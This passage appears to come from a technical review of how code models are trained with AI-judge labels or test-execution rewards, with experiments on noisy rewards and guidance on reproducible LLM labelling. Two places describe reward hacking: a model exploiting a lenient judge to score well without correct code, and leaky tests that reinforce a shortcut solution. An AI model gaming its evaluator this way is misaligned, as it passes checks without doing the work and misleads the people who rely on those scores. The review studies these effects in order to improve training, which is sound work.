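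The next table shows average scores on the test instructions, on a scale of 1 to 10. Both judges compared each answer to one by GPT-4. The last column is the share of HumanEval problems that the model solved on the first attempt.

| Training | Score from GPT-3.5 | Score from GPT-4 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.46 | 4.72 | 37.9% |
| GPT-4's answers | 5.83 | 5.84 | 51.2% |
| GPT-3.5's preferences | 6.79 | 5.08 | 42.3% |
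| GPT-4's answers, then GPT-3.5's preferences | 7.08 | 5.85 | 43.1% |

A model was trained first on GPT-4's answers and then on GPT-3.5's preferences. The second step raised the score GPT-3.5 gave it by 1.25 points, but raised GPT-4's score by only 0.01 and lowered the model's HumanEval result by eight points. The model had clearly moved towards what GPT-3.5 rated highly, but those preferences were a poor guide to correctness because GPT-3.5's ratings barely distinguished solutions that passed their tests from those that failed. GPT-4 rated passing solutions clearly higher.

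GPT-4's view of style and readability may still have been wrong. Two of the researchers scored 100 answers by the trained model, and GPT-3.5 agreed with them better than GPT-4 did on four of the five qualities, although they counted scores up to two points apart as agreement, which is generous on a ten-point scale. The preferences may have improved some qualities that GPT-4 undervalued, but testing a trained model only with the judge that trained it cannot show whether they did.

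### Replacing test results with a judge's opinion

Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, compared a judge's labels with execution labels in the same training process. Their method, STEP-KTODER, labels each function in a program as well as the whole program. A program can fail because of one function while the others are fine, and a single "fail" label would count against all of them. It works as follows:

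1. A code-writing model rewrites a known solution as several functions. The rewritten solution must still pass the original tests.
2. The same model writes test inputs for each function, and running the known solution supplies the expected outputs.
3. The model being trained receives the program with the function bodies removed and fills them in, eight times for each problem.
4. Software inserts each new function into the known solution and runs the function's tests. The whole new program also runs against the original tests.
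5. Training raises the probability of functions and programs that passed and lowers that of those that failed. It uses up to one passing and one failing program per problem.

The training method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each item, not a pair to compare.

To test whether running the code was necessary, the team had GPT-5.4 mini read 88,469 functions and their tests and predict whether each function would pass. The model was right about 94.1% of the functions that failed but only 52.2% of those that passed. Overall, its predictions matched the test results 73.2% of the time.

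That overall figure also depends on the mixture of functions in the sample. In the training data, about 2.5 functions passed for every one that failed. Out of 350 functions, 250 would therefore pass and 100 would fail. With the judge's error rates, the labels would be:

| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail |
|---|---|---|
| 250 functions that pass | 130.5 | 119.5 |
| 100 functions that fail | 5.9 | 94.1 |

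The judge would label about 214 functions "fail", and about 120 of those labels (56%) would be wrong. Overall, 64% of its labels would be right, compared with 71% if it labelled every function "pass". Its "pass" labels would be right 96% of the time, but it would give them to only about half of the correct functions.

The team then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B with each set of function labels, keeping everything else the same. The scores are the share of tasks solved in BigCodeBench Hard and LiveCodeBench, two collections of difficult programming tasks.

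| Source of the function labels | BigCodeBench Hard | LiveCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.101 | 0.100 | 0.860 |
| None, only whole-program labels | 0.115 | 0.116 | 0.878 |
| Running the tests | 0.128 | 0.127 | 0.878 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.095 | 0.112 | 0.860 |

After training with the judge's labels, the model solved fewer of the BigCodeBench Hard tasks than after training without function labels, and slightly fewer than before training. More than half of the judge's "fail" labels were probably wrong, so training often lowered the probability the model gave to correct functions.

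The differences are only a few tasks. BigCodeBench Hard has 148 tasks, so the scores of 0.128, 0.115 and 0.095 correspond to 19, 17 and 14 solved tasks. The gain from execution labels appeared in all three pairs of training runs, but the paper reports only one run with the judge's labels. On MBPP+, an easier benchmark, that run did slightly better than the one with execution labels. The drop with the judge's labels is still credible because it also appears on LiveCodeBench and HumanEval, and the judge's errors are a clear explanation for it.

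Some of the execution labels were also wrong. For one function that compared pairs of shoes, the only usable test was an empty list, so a wrong version passed. But further checks suggest that most labels were sound. When the team introduced 27,958 small changes into correct functions, the tests caught 92.6% of them. In failing programs that contained both passing and failing functions, replacing the functions labelled "fail" with correct versions repaired 74.9% of the programs, while replacing the same number labelled "pass" repaired 1.2%.

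Some of the benefit came from functions that failed their own tests although the whole program passed. One task-scheduling program calculated too short a time for some inputs, but the original tests never used them. When the team left out these conflicting labels, the score on BigCodeBench Hard fell back to 0.115. Deleting all conflicting labels may therefore remove useful information along with the mistakes.

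### Random reward errors in reinforcement learning

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion about wrong feedback in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems), each with three tests. The model wrote 16 solutions each time a problem came up, and each solution's reward was the share of tests it passed. In some runs, each time a problem came up, there was a fixed probability that the test results of all 16 solutions would be flipped, so that every pass became a failure and every failure a pass.

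The researchers then measured the share of tests passed on 90 other problems, using correct test results. The table shows the average of two measurements taken late in training.

| Chance of flipping a group's results | Average score | Difference from no flips, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 | |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
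| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |

At every tested error rate up to 20%, the average stayed within one point of the clean result, but the intervals are wide enough to allow a loss of three or four points, so this does not prove the errors were harmless. At 50%, the average fell to 0.355 and the runs varied widely.

Results were less consistent when a judge model replaced running the tests. The judge read the code and tests and predicted which tests would pass. The trained model's highest score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with an average of 0.900 with real test results. Each judge was tried in only one training run. Both judges accepted over 90% of the correct answers they saw, but a larger share of the small judge's "pass" labels were wrong.

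### Why flipped groups still teach the right lesson

The training method, group relative policy optimisation, compares a model's solutions to the same problem. Each solution gets an advantage, which measures how much better or worse its reward is than the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training raises the probability of solutions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. If one of four solutions passes all its tests and the other three fail all of theirs, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the passing solution an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58.

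Flipping the whole group changes every reward *r* to 1 − *r*. The average changes in the same way, from *m* to 1 − *m*, while the standard deviation stays the same. The numerator becomes:

(1 − *r*) − (1 − *m*) = −(*r* − *m*)

So every advantage keeps its size but changes sign. In the example, the passing solution now has −1.73 and each of the others has +0.58. If the flip happens with probability *p* and the true advantage is *A*, the expected advantage is:

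(1 − *p*) × *A* + *p* × (−*A*) = (1 − 2*p*) × *A*

At a flip rate of *p* = 20%, the expected advantage is 60% of its true value. It falls to 20% of its true value at *p* = 40% and to zero at 50%. Below 50%, the average update is weaker but still in the right direction. By the late measurements, each problem had come up about 33 times, so at a 20% flip rate roughly 26 updates would have been in the right direction and 7 in the wrong direction.

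The formula explains why learning remains possible, but it doesn't predict the final score. The training method also limits the size of each update. The formula holds exactly only for groups in which every solution contained a code block, because solutions without one received a fixed penalty that the flips didn't change.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes a related experiment with Qwen2.5-3B and 10,239 Python problems, in which software decides independently for each solution whether to flip its reward. According to Plesner and colleagues, the paper predicts that such noise mainly slows learning, as long as the rewards still carry some correct information.

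### Errors with the same rate but different effects

Even random errors can affect training differently at the same error rate. Plesner and colleagues compared several ways of flipping 10% of the test results. With Qwen3 8B, the highest score averaged 0.891 when they flipped the results of whole groups of solutions, 0.864 when they flipped those of individual solutions, and 0.854 when they flipped individual test results. The last two figures come from only two runs each, but a second model also did better with group flips. Flipping a single solution's results can put a wrong solution above the right ones in the same group, and the formula above does not apply to such flips.

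Some errors give every solution in a group the same reward, so all the advantages are zero and the group contributes nothing to training. This is less harmful than a misleading reward. In one exploratory run, half of the groups had all their passes changed to failures, while only 5% had all their failures changed to passes. The model still reached a highest score of 0.896. Most of these errors left no difference in reward between solutions, and only about 2.5% of the groups had their results reversed.

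Errors that persist can do more damage. Suppose a problem's tests fail to catch a shortcut, and the model writes one correct solution, one that uses the shortcut, and two that fail. The true rewards would be 1, 0, 0 and 0, giving the shortcut an advantage of −0.58. But the faulty tests give 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the correct solution and the shortcut both have an advantage of +1. The same error recurs whenever the model tries the shortcut on this problem, so later updates make the shortcut more likely instead of correcting the mistake.

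*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) makes this argument about real test suites. It cites an audit of two public collections of coding tasks, in which 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks had tests that accepted at least one wrong solution. These errors are tied to particular tasks and always reward wrong code, so they don't average out over training. The paper describes their average effect on new problems as bounded, so they need not ruin a model. Plesner and colleagues also state that their controlled experiments did not include persistent errors.

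### Reconciling the two results

Error rates alone cannot explain why GPT-5.4 mini's labels did so much more harm than random flips. GPT-5.4 mini labelled 52.2% of passing functions and 5.9% of failing functions "pass", a gap of about 46 percentage points. Random flips at a rate of 27% would leave the same gap, because 73% of passing functions and 27% of failing ones would be labelled "pass". In the reinforcement-learning study, group flips at 25% and 30% lowered performance by only 1.4 and 2.0 points, whereas GPT-5.4 mini's labels made the model worse than training without function-level feedback.

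The two studies used different models and training methods, so this comparison is loose, but two differences probably matter. The random flips changed from one encounter to the next, while a judge is likely to make the same mistake on similar code. The training methods also use feedback differently. Group-based reinforcement learning compares solutions to the same problem, so a judge that scores them all too harshly by the same amount does no harm. KTO uses each label separately, so a wrong "fail" label directly trains the model away from a correct function.

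Comparing solutions is still not safe with every judge. The small judge in the reinforcement-learning study accepted too much wrong code, the opposite weakness from GPT-5.4 mini. Its rewards kept rising during training while the model's results on real tests declined. A model in training can learn to exploit its judge by producing output that scores well without being correct. It is unclear from the study whether such exploitation caused the decline, because the rewards and the real test results came from different problems.

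Other judges have done better. *CodeScaler* (2026) reports that scores from a model trained to evaluate programs consistently led to better results in reinforcement learning than rewards from executing the code. Training on 44,000 problems without any tests improved the base model by 14.64 points. This is evidence that running code does not always give the best feedback. Two possible reasons are that tests can miss errors and that they cannot distinguish between solutions when all of them pass or all of them fail, whereas a score can still separate better solutions from worse ones.

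These results suggest testing a judge on the kind of code it will label for training. On a sample that can be run, the team can calculate how often the judge accepts passing code and how often it accepts failing code, then check whether the mistakes recur on particular problems or styles. The team can also keep some problems with reliable tests out of training. If the judge's scores on those problems rise while the test results do not improve, training should stop until someone has read the code. The trained model needs testing too, because a poor filter was worse than no filter in the ExLabel experiment.

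### Training the judge on test results

Teams with many past test results can use them to improve the judge. In *SWE-CRITIX*, Hu and Chong (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to read the complete log of a coding agent's attempt to fix an issue and decide whether the attempt succeeded. The attempts all came from one agent using Qwen3-Coder-480B, and tests had already shown which ones worked.

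For 10,390 attempts, GPT-5.5 compared a successful and a failed attempt at the same issue and explained why the outcomes differed. The judge was first trained to write similar explanations followed by a verdict. Reinforcement learning then trained it on about 109,000 other attempts, with a reward of +1 when its verdict matched the test result and −1 when it did not. Hu and Chong evaluated it on 43,445 attempts at issues outside its training data.

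| Version of the judge | Verdicts that were right | Successful attempts recognised | Failed attempts recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57% | 85% | under 1% |
| After learning from explanations | 66% | 67% | 62% |
| After reinforcement learning | 78% | 85% | 64% |

Before training, the model almost never labelled an attempt a failure. It identified 51 of the 14,704 failed attempts, and nearly a tenth of its answers had no readable verdict. GPT-5.4 mini had the opposite tendency, to reject correct functions, so a team cannot assume that a judge will be too lenient or that it will be too strict.

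The accuracy figures make the improvement look larger than it is, because 66% of the test attempts were successful. Labelling every attempt a success would have matched the judge's accuracy after the first stage. The final version beat this baseline by 12 points overall, but on attempts from R2E-Gym, one of the three sources, it scored 62%, below the baseline's 68%.

The final judge could help filter attempts that nobody can run. Of the attempts it approved, 18% had failed their tests, compared with 34% of all attempts. Its verdicts might be less accurate for another agent's work, since all its training and test examples came from a single agent. *JURIST* (2026) addresses this problem by giving more weight in training to harder problems and to code from stronger models. It also uses test results as the judge's reward.

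Hu and Chong leave it to future work to use their judge as a reward for training coding agents. The judge's accuracy of 78% would not be enough to predict how well that training would work, because the judge might keep approving the same kinds of failed attempt. Any errors in the tests also affected the judge's own training. Whenever a weak test suite accepted a wrong patch, the training rewarded the judge for approving it.

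## Recording how labels were made and rechecking them when the model changes

To check a label or repeat the labelling later, people need to know which model produced it and what instructions and text the model was given. Published studies often don't provide enough to find out. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) examined 85 papers on language models from two software-engineering conferences in 2024. Of these, 69 used OpenAI models, and 18 of the 69 seemed at first to come with complete, working code and data, but only five did. The researchers reran those five studies several times. None reproduced fully, two seemed to reproduce in part, and three did not seem to reproduce at all.

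These papers cover research with language models in general, not only labelling. But 13 of the 18 attempts failed before anyone could check whether the model had changed. Better records would have prevented many of those failures, and such records take little work if a team keeps them from the start.

### What to keep

The next table lists what a labelling project should save. The last column shows what Baltes and colleagues ask for in their guidelines for software-engineering studies, last revised in June 2026.

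| What to keep | What can go wrong without it | Status in the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version and the date of each run | Nobody can tell whether labels from March and June came from the same model | Required |
| Settings, such as the temperature | A rerun gives different labels, and nobody knows whether the settings or the model caused it | Required for settings the team chose, recommended for defaults |
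| Full instructions and category definitions | Readers cannot tell what "bug" meant | Required |
| Labelled examples in the prompt | The same examples may also be in the test sample, which inflates accuracy | Required to explain how the team chose them, recommended to publish them |
| Raw answers | Mistakes in the software that extracts the labels go unnoticed | Recommended |
| Unusable answers | The reported accuracy covers only the items the model managed to label | No separate item |
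| Each model's vote and the rule for combining votes | Nobody can check whether the models share errors | Recommended for the rule |
| The audit sample, with error counts for each category | A good average hides a category the model usually gets wrong | Recommended to check labels against people's |

Saving the model's raw answers is more important than "recommended" implies. Extraction software that looks for the word "bug" anywhere in an answer, for example, would record "not a bug" as "bug". With the raw answers, someone can fix the software and extract the labels again without paying for new answers. Once a provider retires a model, its saved answers are also the only direct evidence of how it labelled the items.

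The text of each item also belongs in the record, because people edit issues and add comments, so a link may later lead to something different from what the model read. Projects that save only the winning label lose the individual votes, which adds to the shortage of datasets with individual ratings that Ahmed and colleagues faced.

### What the guidelines ask for

Twenty-two researchers wrote the guidelines. Most of the requirements concern disclosure, while most of the recommendations concern method. A study that uses a model to label items must say so and publish the labelling guide. If the model is used as a judge, the study must also report the criteria, the scale and any examples in the prompt.

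A team that replaces human labellers with models must explain whether and how this is justified, and should support the explanation with the agreement threshold and expert check described earlier. Baltes and colleagues also recommend running an open model for comparison, since anyone can download it and keep a copy. Two people can then check whether they have the same copy by comparing checksums, which are short codes calculated from a file.

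Even complete records don't guarantee identical labels on a rerun. With the temperature at zero, small rounding differences can still change which token the model picks, and the rest of the output may then change too. OpenAI supplies a "fingerprint" that identifies the system behind a model. A new fingerprint shows that the system has changed, but researchers can't use the old one to restore the earlier system.

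The guidelines advise reviewers to treat a missing version or setting as a minor revision in most cases. That is reasonable if the researchers have the information and left it out, but a team that never recorded the version may be unable to recover it.

### What published studies leave out

*From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 42 studies of model judges in software engineering, 26 of them from the first eight months of 2025. It counts 27 publications that used judges to evaluate generated code, but only one that dealt with bug reports and one with commit messages.

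They found that studies often compare model judges with people on only a few hundred items, such as 450 items spread over three tasks, 420 code summaries, or 363 pieces of generated code. Many studies also combine the human ratings into one "correct" label, so readers cannot see where people disagreed. A single agreement score does not show whether a model's errors are random or follow a pattern, and few studies examine bias.

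The review doesn't count how many of the 42 studies have each problem, or how many leave out the model version or the prompt. Two other surveys, cited by Baltes and colleagues, do give counts. The first found that each of 72 security and software-engineering papers had at least one pitfall specific to language models, and that the papers discussed only 15.7% of these pitfalls. The second covered 572 code benchmarks and found that 64% relied on a single run without controlling for randomness.

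Missing details make conflicting results hard to resolve. Wang, Guo and colleagues found that older text metrics matched people's ratings of code summaries better than language-model judges did, while the study that introduced the CODERPE judging method found the opposite. A review by He and colleagues attributes such conflicts to differences in datasets, prompts and settings. Readers need these details from both studies to work out which difference is responsible. The review also recommends publishing the full range of human ratings and reporting results separately for items on which people agreed and those on which they disagreed.

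### Labelling as measurement

Imran and Zaman (2026) argue in *OLAF* that a model labeller is a measuring instrument and that researchers should test it like any other. They propose examining six properties, including reliability, which is agreement between individual labellers, whether people or models, and consensus, which is agreement across a whole group. Two others are aggregation, the way a project combines several labels into one (for example, by majority vote or the Dawid-Skene method), and transparency, which means documenting the model, prompt and settings.

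Calibration is how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. One measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.9, the squared difference is 0.81 for a wrong label and 0.01 for a right one. If calibration is poor, a project should not use confidence to decide which items people review.

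The last property, drift, is a change in the model's behaviour over time or between prompts. Some of the proposed measures need only the labels, while others compare the model's internal activity, which users of a hosted model usually cannot see, before and after a change.

*OLAF* is a position paper. Imran and Zaman leave testing the framework to future work, so it is not yet known whether following it makes labels more reproducible. They note that some tasks may not need all six checks, and that the framework may not suit questions on which experts will always disagree. The framework's most immediately useful part is a simple check for drift.

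### When a hosted model changes

Suppose a team has a hosted model label 10,000 issues in random order, and the provider updates the model halfway through. The model labels 40% of the first 5,000 issues as bugs and 46% of the second 5,000. Because the order was random, both halves should contain about the same share of bugs, and a gap of six points is far too large to be due to chance. If the team had labelled the issues in date order, the effect of the update would have looked like a real rise in the share of bugs.

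Requesting a dated version, such as "gpt-4o-2024-05-13" instead of "gpt-4o", reduces this risk. OpenAI promises not to make changes that affect the output of a dated version, but Angermeir and colleagues point out that nobody has shown how well OpenAI keeps this promise. Providers also retire old versions, sometimes before a project ends.

Imran and Zaman therefore suggest keeping a fixed set of 50 to 100 issues that at least two experts have labelled with a kappa of 0.6 or more. Whenever the model, prompt or settings change, the team has the model label this set again and compares the results. Suppose the team in the example has a larger set of 200 issues, of which 80 are bugs:

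| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Issues labelled "bug" | 80 (40%) | 92 (46%) |
| Bugs found, out of 80 | 68 | 72 |
| False alarms, out of 120 other issues | 12 | 20 |
| Kappa with the experts' labels | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Kappa alone would give little reason for concern, but the counts show that the new version labels issues as bugs more readily. It finds four more bugs but also wrongly labels eight more issues as bugs. Imran and Zaman also suggest comparing the shares of each label with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical shares and at most 1. Here it is only about 0.003, so the percentages are easier to interpret.

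Counting the individual labels that changed also helps. Suppose 14 issues switched to "bug" and two switched away from it. If switches in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.4% of the time. With 100 issues and the same rates, the split would be seven to one, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time. A check using the proposed 50 to 100 issues could therefore easily miss a shift that matters.

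Researchers can detect a shift without human labels by comparing the labels both versions give to 1,000 other issues, which costs only the price of the model calls. They need the experts' labels only to find out which version is more accurate. Running one version twice on the same issues shows how many labels change without any update.

This comparison is impossible if the old version is no longer available and nobody saved its labels for the fixed set. The team should therefore label the set on the first day, save the labels, and relabel the set regularly, since a provider may not announce every change.

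If the versions differ noticeably, relabelling everything with one of them is usually safest. This is cheap for short texts, and the team can reuse the human labels in its audit sample because they don't depend on the model. It still has to recalculate the model's errors for the version it uses.

Relabelling can be too expensive when each item takes a lot of work, as in the vulnerability audit that cost about $60,000. A team that needs only a total can instead correct the total for each half separately, using the audited items from that half. This would not be enough for training a classifier, because it would still learn from two different standards for what counts as a bug.

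### When the model may have seen the labels

A model's training data may include a public dataset's labels. If the model has memorized them, its agreement with that dataset will overstate how well it labels new items, and it may repeat the dataset's mistakes. In the survey of 572 code benchmarks, 82.5% did not address this risk.

The most direct test of whether a model has memorised public labels is to compare how often it matches human labels on public items and on similar items written after its training data ends. If a model matches 88% of the labels on public issues but only 79% on 200 new issues that the same people labelled under the same rules, it may have memorised the public labels, or the new issues may be harder.

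Testing an older model whose training ended before the dataset appeared can help distinguish these explanations. If it scores about 75% on both sets, the new issues are probably no harder, which makes memorisation more likely. If its score also drops by nine points, the new issues are probably harder.

Another test is to rewrite the public items without changing their correct labels, for example by renaming variables or paraphrasing an issue. A drop in accuracy may mean that the model had recognised the originals. But rewriting can affect a model for other reasons, as it did with the judges that reacted to random variable names. The team should therefore rewrite some new items in the same way and check whether accuracy drops less on those.

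Some datasets contain a canary string, a piece of text that appears nowhere else. A model that can reproduce the string has almost certainly trained on a copy of the file or on text that quotes it. Failure to reproduce it proves little, because the model may have learned the labels without memorising the string. For the few models with public training data, researchers can search that data for the dataset's items.

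The same problem can affect a project's own audit sample. Once the sample is public, a later model may train on it, making it a poor test of that model. Baltes and colleagues recommend keeping some items private and adding a canary string when releasing a benchmark, and both precautions suit an audit sample. They also warn that material sent to a hosted model can end up in the provider's training data. A team should check the provider's terms before sending anything, and should never send the reference labels for its fixed set along with the issues.
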